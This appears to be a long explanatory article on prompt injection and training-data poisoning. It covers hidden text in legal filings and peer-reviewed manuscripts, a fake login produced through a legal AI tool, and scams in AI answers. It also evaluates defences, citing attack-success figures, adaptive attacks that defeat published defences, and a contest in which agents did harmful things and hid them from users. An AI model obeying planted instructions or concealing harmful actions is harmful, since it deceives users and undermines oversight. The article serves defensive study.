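The researchers hid text in a document and disguised it as a quotation from a witness. When they asked Vincent to list the document's direct quotations, its output included a web address that an attacker could control. The software displayed whatever the model produced, so a fake vLex login screen appeared over the chat. Anything a user typed there would have gone to the attacker.

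The hidden text in the two lawsuits was an explicit command to take one side. The fake quotation looked like something the user had asked for, which may be one reason it worked. Pulipaka and colleagues similarly found that planted memories worked better when they were relevant to the user's request.

Vincent's user could be harmed just by trusting a login screen in a product she used every day, even if she believed nothing false about the law. The usual advice to lawyers who use AI is to check each quotation against the original document, but that check might come too late.

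vLex fixed the flaw after the researchers disclosed it, and the article mentions no real victims. The test proves that a planted document could change the output of a commercial legal product, but not that anyone outside the test fell for it.

### Hidden prompts in peer review

Some researchers who review papers for journals and conferences use language models to do so. In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei reported that it had found hidden instructions to AI systems in 17 preprints from 14 institutions. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) analysed 18 such manuscripts. Some of the prompts simply demanded a positive review, while others set out in detail how the model should evaluate the paper.

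One author said the hidden prompt was inappropriate and planned to withdraw the paper. Another defended it as a trap for "lazy reviewers" who use AI where the rules forbid it.

Lin rejects this defence because the prompts consistently favoured the authors. The defence has the same weakness as Elliott's claim to have been auditing the court. A prompt that asks for praise is also a poor trap, because a reviewer who had read the paper and liked it could write a favourable review too.

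In 2026 the organisers of ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, tried to catch reviewers who used language models. They hid instructions in the papers they sent out for review, telling any model that read them to include certain unusual phrases in its review. The phrases turned up in reviews by about 500 people who had agreed not to use language models. The organisers rejected nearly 500 papers that these reviewers had submitted.

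ICML's trap is good evidence that hidden text can pass through a model into a document that a person submits as their own. Each paper had its own phrases, so they were very unlikely to appear by chance. But the phrases did not make a review more favourable, and adding a phrase to a text is easier than reversing a judgement. The trap also could not catch reviewers who noticed the phrases and deleted them, or whose model ignored the instruction.

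There is no public evidence that hidden text changed a paper's score or got it accepted. The 18 manuscripts Lin examined show that some authors tried to influence reviews, but reviews are often confidential and outsiders cannot tell which reviewers used a model. Experiments by Wanjura and colleagues suggest that many attempts would fail, since hidden instructions barely affected the grades that most leading models gave.

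### Scams in AI answers

The clearest cases of financial loss involve false information with no known hidden instruction. In August 2025, the Washington Post reported on a man who searched Google for the customer service number of the cruise line Royal Caribbean. The AI summary above the search results gave him a scammer's number. He called it, gave his card details to someone posing as a company representative and later found fraudulent charges.

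In this case, a person clearly acted on a wrong answer, but it is less clear how much the AI summary added to the danger. Scammers were posting false customer service numbers online long before search engines had AI summaries, and he might have found the same number in an ordinary list of results. But a list might also have shown him the company's own website, whereas the summary presented one number as the answer.

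In November 2024, a cryptocurrency trader reported losing about $2,500 after asking ChatGPT for help with a trading program. ChatGPT recommended a fraudulent service, and the program sent that service the private key to the trader's wallet, which gave the scammers control of the money. The trader's report does not establish whether the model learned about the service in training or found it through a search.

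In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's chatbot misinformed him about discounted fares for bereaved travellers. He had kept a screenshot of the answer, which made the case unusually easy to prove. There was no sign that an outsider had influenced the chatbot, so the case shows only that people can lose money by acting on wrong answers.

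None of these cases shows a hidden instruction leading a person to a wrong decision. The two scams resemble the false article about Tarvoxil more than the hidden line on the shop's page.

### Why successful cases may go unreported

The court cases are public because somebody found the hidden text, and people are more likely to find it when the instruction fails. Galileu's alert stopped the instruction and exposed the lawyers. If a judge's software had obeyed the text and produced a plausible summary, the judge would have had little reason to look for white text. Sagin points out that copying a document into a plain text editor reveals it, but few people will do that unless something seems wrong.

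If failed attempts come to light more often than successful ones, the public record can make the success rate look much lower than it is. In an invented example, 20 of 100 attempts work. If half of the failures but only 5% of the successes come to light, the record will contain 40 failures and one success, and the success rate will appear to be about 2% instead of 20%. However, the lack of confirmed successes in real cases is also what we would expect if every attempt had failed.

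Finding the hidden text later would not prove that it changed a decision. An investigator would need to know which model read the document and what it produced, then run it again without the hidden text. The decision-maker might also have to admit relying on AI, which could be embarrassing or against the rules. Courts have had little need to investigate this, because both Spader and the judge in Parauapebas treated the attempt as enough for a penalty.

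Some kinds of harm are also easier to notice than others. Victims of fraud see a charge on their bank statement. If an assistant wrongly told a man that Tarvoxil was safe with his blood-pressure tablets, he might blame a bad reaction on his illness and never mention the assistant to his doctor. Known cases may therefore overrepresent financial scams compared with bad medical advice.

Reporting can also make the problem look larger than it is. News outlets report attempts even when they have no effect, and a fraud victim who saw a false number in several places may remember only the AI answer. The headline of *A tentativa 'invisível' de manipular a Justiça com IA* (Tavares, 2026) quotes a description of the Brazilian cases as just the tip of the iceberg. There may be many more attempts, but that would not mean that many of them had worked.

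A systematic search avoids part of this bias because it can find attempts whether or not they succeeded. In May, Benjamin said that Brazil's Superior Court of Justice was mapping every attempt, according to GZH. *STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40 peças processuais* (Bonin, 2026) reported that by November the court had found hidden commands in at least 40 filings.

The court could test whether any hidden command worked by comparing the drafts its AI system produces from each filing with and without the hidden text. A count of filings cannot show this. The test would need the version of the system that was running when each filing arrived, because a command that affected that version might not affect a newer one.

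## Tests of defences for models and training data

Brazil's Superior Court of Justice says its software neutralised hidden commands, and Galileu kept one from reaching its model. Researchers and developers test such defences by attacking them. Some defences work while a model answers a question, and others work on the text a developer collects for training.

### Training a model to rank instructions

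A developer can fine-tune a model on examples in which two sources give conflicting instructions. A user might ask for a summary of the shop's page, which contains a hidden instruction to call Tarvoxil safe. The training rewards a summary that ignores the hidden instruction and penalises one that obeys it. After many such examples, the model tends to put the developer's instructions first, the user's second and retrieved text last, but nothing in the software enforces this order. Ye and colleagues found that a passage's style can outweigh its role marker, which may explain some of the failures.

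Developers report their own tests of this resistance in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. Gray Swan, a security company, tests many developers' models and publishes the results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

The table gives some of the 2026 results. VentureBeat reported the figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic's system card. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives the browsing result for Opus 5. The July results on Gray Swan's benchmark come from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's figure. The December results come from iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

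| Model | Who measured it | Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | Restricted coding | 0% in 200 attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | Operating a computer through its screen | 17.8% at one attempt, 78.6% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | Web browsing | 0% in 129 scenarios |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | Its benchmark, July | 0.2% at one attempt, 2.0% within 15 |
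| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan | Its benchmark, July | 20.0% within 15 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | Indirect injection | 2.87% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan | Its benchmark, December | 2.3% within 15 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Gray Swan | Its benchmark, December | 64.7% within 15 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan | Its benchmark, December | 94.3% within 15 |

A model can resist attacks in one setting and be vulnerable to them in another. Attacks on Opus 4.6 never worked in the coding test, but 78.6% eventually worked when it operated a computer through its screen. Anthropic's extra safeguards reduced that rate only to 57.1%.

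The browsing result for Opus 5 is strong, but the true rate of successful attacks could still be as high as 2.3% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval), assuming the 129 scenarios were a random sample of what the model will meet. Anthropic also ran most of the evaluations itself, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5. The next version, Opus 5.5, did about as well or better on every injection test Anthropic reported, although the company found it more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

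OpenAI reported that about one direct attack in 10,000 succeeded against GPT-6 Sol, compared with one indirect attack in 35. These rates cannbe ranked against Anthropic's because the companies use different tests. In 2026, VentureBeat compared four developers' safety documents and found that they did not all use the same benchmarks.

Gray Swan's results are more useful for comparing companies. iAfrica reports that open models, which anyone can download and run, were generally easier to manipulate than closed ones. A hospital that hosts an open model to keep patient data private may therefore have to add more protection of its own. Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations independently. It developed some new benchmarks with Nvidia, whose Nemotron model came last on the injection benchmark. The July and December rates may not be comparable, because the December results use version 2.0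 of that benchmark.

### Screening what the model reads

Software around a model can reduce the risk further. In Anthropic's browsing tests, an attacker had 100 attempts in each scenario. With no added safeguards, 13.8% of attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 8.0% of attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded. Improved safeguards cut these rates to 1.9% and 1.4%, so the safeguards made a bigger difference in these tests than the choice of model.

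A screening program checks each page, email or document before the model reads it and blocks anything that looks like an injection. It may search for known phrases or use a second model trained to recognise attacks. A phrase search would probably catch much of what is on the web now, since Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the instructions they collected. But they found those instructions by searching for known phrases, so they could have missed many unusual wordings.

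David C warns against lists of blocked phrases because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Goh and colleagues still recommend that hospitals screen for known injection patterns as one of four layers of defence. The others are access controls, output checks and human approval.

Screening also produces false alarms. Suppose a program catches 90% of injections and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless pages (invented figures). In a million pages from Common Crawl, about eight would contain an injection. The program would catch about seven and block about 10,000 harmless pages.

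The screening tool PromptGuard discards any document it flags, including the information the user needed, so even a correct flag can stop an assistant from doing its job. Under one attack described in Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026), an agent using PromptGuard finished only 16.19% of its users' tasks. PromptGuard would have scored highly on a test that counted only blocked attacks.

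*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues for combining detectors that rely on unrelated signals, because an attacker must then evade all of them with the same text. If two detectors each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, together they miss 1%. But false alarms add up, so two detectors that each flag 1% of harmless pages would together flag about 2%.

### Showing the model only what a person would see

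Software can also display a page as a browser would and pass on only the text a person could see. The hidden line on the shop's page would then never reach the assistant. This could filter out most of the instructions now on the web, because most of those that Khodayari and colleagues found were invisible to an ordinary visitor.

Deciding what a person can see is hard. Some of the lettering that Clusmann and colleagues added to medical images was visible but too faint to notice easily. Web pages also hide text for good reasons, such as describing images to blind visitors, and a strict filter would discard that text too.

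Khodayari and colleagues came closest to measuring the effect of removing hidden text. They compared page formats and found that models followed fewer instructions in a structured snapshot of the displayed page than in plain text. The snapshot also preserves cues about page structure, so the difference may not be due only to the removal of hidden text.

### Attackers who adapt

Many developers have tested their defences against a fixed list of known attacks. They can adjust a defence until it stops everything on the list, but that is little evidence that it will stop other attacks. A real attacker can see that an attempt failed, change the text and try again, so the defence has to stop every version.

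Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. Most of the defences had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two of the defences used extra prompting to keep the model's attention on the user's request. Fixed attacks had succeeded against these two as little as 1% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. *Beyond Pattern Matching* describes a similar study by Zhan and colleagues, in which adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against each of eight defences.

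These tests favour the attacker. Nasr and colleagues assumed the attacker had plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, regardless of how much effort it took. The owner of the shop's page cannot watch each patient's assistant respond to it, but he could practise on the same assistant through his own account before publishing the page. His chance of success therefore probably lies between those measured for fixed and adaptive attacks.

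Developers can also train a model on attacks that worked, but a large collection may contain many versions of the same trick. In an experiment described by Help Net Security, researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH in Sweden ran two automated attack tools against Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They then retrained a separate copy of the model on each tool's successful attacks. One tool had found 7,132 and the other 4,282.

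The researchers then tried new attacks on 40 tasks they had chosen because an unprotected model was weak on them. In the worst case, the copy trained on the larger collection failed on 19 tasks and the copy trained on the smaller one failed on 11. With so few tasks, that gap could be chance, but the larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups.

Their own method, PIPETTE, rewards an attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Standard attacks then succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who rewrote their text over around 250 tries exploited up to 10% of the 40 weak spots. The protected model also completed slightly more ordinary tasks than the original, 64.95% against 61.86%, so the gain in safety did not come from refusing tasks.

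OpenAI reports in *GPT-Red* (2026) that its latest models had already saturated the commonly used robustness tests, so the tests could no longer show much difference between them. OpenAI therefore trained a model to find new weaknesses before release.

### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

A developer can instead assume that a model will sometimes obey planted text, and limit what the model can do. David C compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider tricks into using powers the outsider does not have. He recommends limits enforced by ordinary code, and cites a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model reads text from someone, its powers should drop to that person's level. An assistant reading a stranger's email should not be able to send the user's files, because the stranger cannot.

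Some designs divide the work between two models. The first receives only the user's request and plans the steps. The second reads the untrusted pages but has no tools, and its output can fill gaps in the plan but cannot add steps. If the man with the blood-pressure tablets asks an assistant to look up Tarvoxil and email the answer to his wife, the plan fixes the recipient before any model reads the shop's page, so the hidden line cannot redirect the email.

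Information flow control labels each piece of data by its source and applies that label to anything the system derives from it. Code can then block an action that depends on untrusted data. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that uses this method to prevent indirect injection in agents.

Strict separation makes some useful tasks harder. If a user wants an assistant to follow the directions in an email from his doctor's office, the correct next step depends on text he did not write. The system then has to ask him for permission, refuse or relax its rules. A fixed list of actions doesn't remove the risk, since Jev sometimes chose a harmful action from its list.

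An experiment in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) supports the case for enforcing limits in code. The researchers gave models secrets to protect and ran more than 20,000 attacks against nine combinations of defences, using an attacker that learned from its failures. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A program that checked each answer before the user saw it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

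Such a program has an easier task than one that checks medical advice, because the developer knows the secret and can specify what to look for. Nobody can list every false sentence about a drug in advance, and even a knowledge graph of the kind Alber and colleagues proposed has gaps.

### Whether the problem can be solved

David C doubts that training or markers can ever fully remove prompt injection, because models have no built-in distinction between instructions and data. He thinks language models may be a poor fit for applications that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved.

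People who favour strict separation can accept all of this about the model and still expect to protect the user, because code that prevents untrusted text from choosing an action works even if the model fails to recognise an attack. David C points developers to work on such designs by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich. He accepts the idea of limiting the damage by design, but disagrees with anyone who claims that a product can stop prompt injection altogether.

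Much of the disagreement therefore depends on what counts as a solution. Separation can completely solve a narrow problem, such as preventing a web page from making an assistant send a file, if the code is correct and the rules cover every way a file could leave. It cannot stop a page from influencing a summary of that page. The low attack success rates for recent models don't settle the disagreement, because they come from tests of particular attacks, and Nasr and colleagues found that near-zero rates had often risen under further testing.

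David C worries more that developers will meanwhile build language models into most applications without planning for prompt injection. If they do, he expects a wave of breaches like the one caused by SQL injection. SQL injection had a reliable fix, yet attacks peaked only around 2010, after many websites had adopted databases without using it.

### Defences for training data

Limits on a model's actions do not remove a false claim that it has already learned. Goh and colleagues recommend that developers record where each dataset came from, how it was selected and which filters they applied, in enough detail for an outsider to check. For a model trained on hospital notes, the record would include the source systems and the periods the notes cover. Goh and colleagues compare this record-keeping to the rules that require drug manufacturers to disclose the origin of their ingredients.

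Source records help a developer find the bad text that unlearning would have to remove. A record that includes a digital fingerprint of each page would also show whether the page had changed since somebody checked it, for example because someone else had bought its expired domain. Hospitals that adopt an open model need similar records for the model itself. Goh and colleagues warn that someone can edit a model's weights directly to insert misinformation without affecting its benchmark scores.

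Deduplication removes repeated text. If somebody posted one false article about Tarvoxil on 250 sites, deduplication would keep a single copy, which would greatly weaken an attack that depends on the number of documents. It would be much less effective against 250 differently worded articles, which Alber and colleagues showed are quick to produce.

Quality filters score each document and discard the worst. They can remove spam and garbled text, but a well-written falsehood may score highly. The bixonimania preprints had abstracts, statistics and references, and the first one passed a preprint server's checks. Goh and colleagues suggest using datasets with more human-moderated content. That would help with anonymous forum posts, but moderation also failed when a peer-reviewed journal published a paper citing the invented disease.

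A developer can check a dataset against lists of retracted papers and remove any it contains. This works only after a paper is retracted, and the paper that cited bixonimania stayed in the literature for 16 months. A model trained during that time would keep whatever it had learned from the paper. Removing the paper from a later dataset would not remove blog posts that repeated its claims.

Developers can also search for signs of planted text, such as an unusual phrase that recurs across unrelated sites. This might find a backdoor's trigger, but it could miss false claims, which can be worded differently each time. Goh and colleagues recommend testing finished models for backdoors as well, and giving them complex clinical problems, which are more likely to reveal faulty reasoning.

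Tian and Rizoiu's results suggest that testers need to ask direct questions too. These questions revealed false beliefs that seldom affected the guessing game, but they missed damage from clean retraining that showed up in the game.

The evidence for all these measures is much weaker than the evidence for defences against injection. Goh et al. make recommendations but do not report an experiment on filtering. Anthropic says it used deduplication and classification on the training data for Opus 5, but its description gives no figures for how much false text they caught or how much useful text they discarded. Souly et al. and Alber et al. put poisoned text directly into their datasets, so their results do not show how much of it a developer's filters would have stopped.

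Suppose a filter removes 90% of poisoned documents and wrongly discards 2% of good text (both figures are invented). In the largest dataset that Souly and colleagues used, it would reduce 250 poisoned documents to 25, well below the 100 that failed to create a backdoor in their tests. It would also discard about 5.2 billion tokens of good text, or nearly 14,000 for every poisoned token it removed. An attacker who knew about the filter could try to offset it by publishing ten times as many documents.

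The text a filter removes may matter little for common subjects, which thousands of other pages cover. For an obscure drug like Tarvoxil, the filter might discard one of the few accurate articles and keep a fluent but false one. A developer who measured only the model's average performance would probably not notice.

### Wrong answers that break no security rule

If the man's assistant can only search the web and write answers, the shop's page cannot make it buy Tarvoxil or send his medical records to a stranger. But the assistant still has to read the page, because it seems to answer his question. If the assistant then tells him that the drug is safe with his tablets, a design that controls actions will not block the answer, because the assistant has taken no unauthorised action.

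Labelling the answer as untrusted would not help much, because almost everything an assistant finds on the web comes from strangers. A correct warning from a hospital's website could carry the same label as the shop's false claim. A link to the source would help only if the man opened it and knew enough to doubt the page.

Attackers can also try to make the answer look normal. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), report a public contest in which participants had to make an agent do something harmful and conceal it from the user. In total, 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and no model resisted them all (Dziemian, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, 2026). Dziemian and colleagues argue that users are likely to accept harmful results when they cannot see the manipulation, but this is an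 inference, because the contest did not test users.

Many designs make a person the last safeguard. Goh and colleagues describe a hospital assistant that drafts discharge instructions and changes to a patient's medicines but cannot enter them in the record until a clinician approves. Approval can stop a change that looks wrong, but it is much weaker if the clinician relies on a summary that the same planted text has altered. ChatGPT's errors lowered the scores of even the AI-trained doctors in Pakistan, and the accuracy cue probably recovered only part of the loss.

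The man with the blood-pressure tablets has no clinician to approve the answer. Unless he asks a pharmacist, he has to notice that a fluent sentence about an unfamiliar drug is false.
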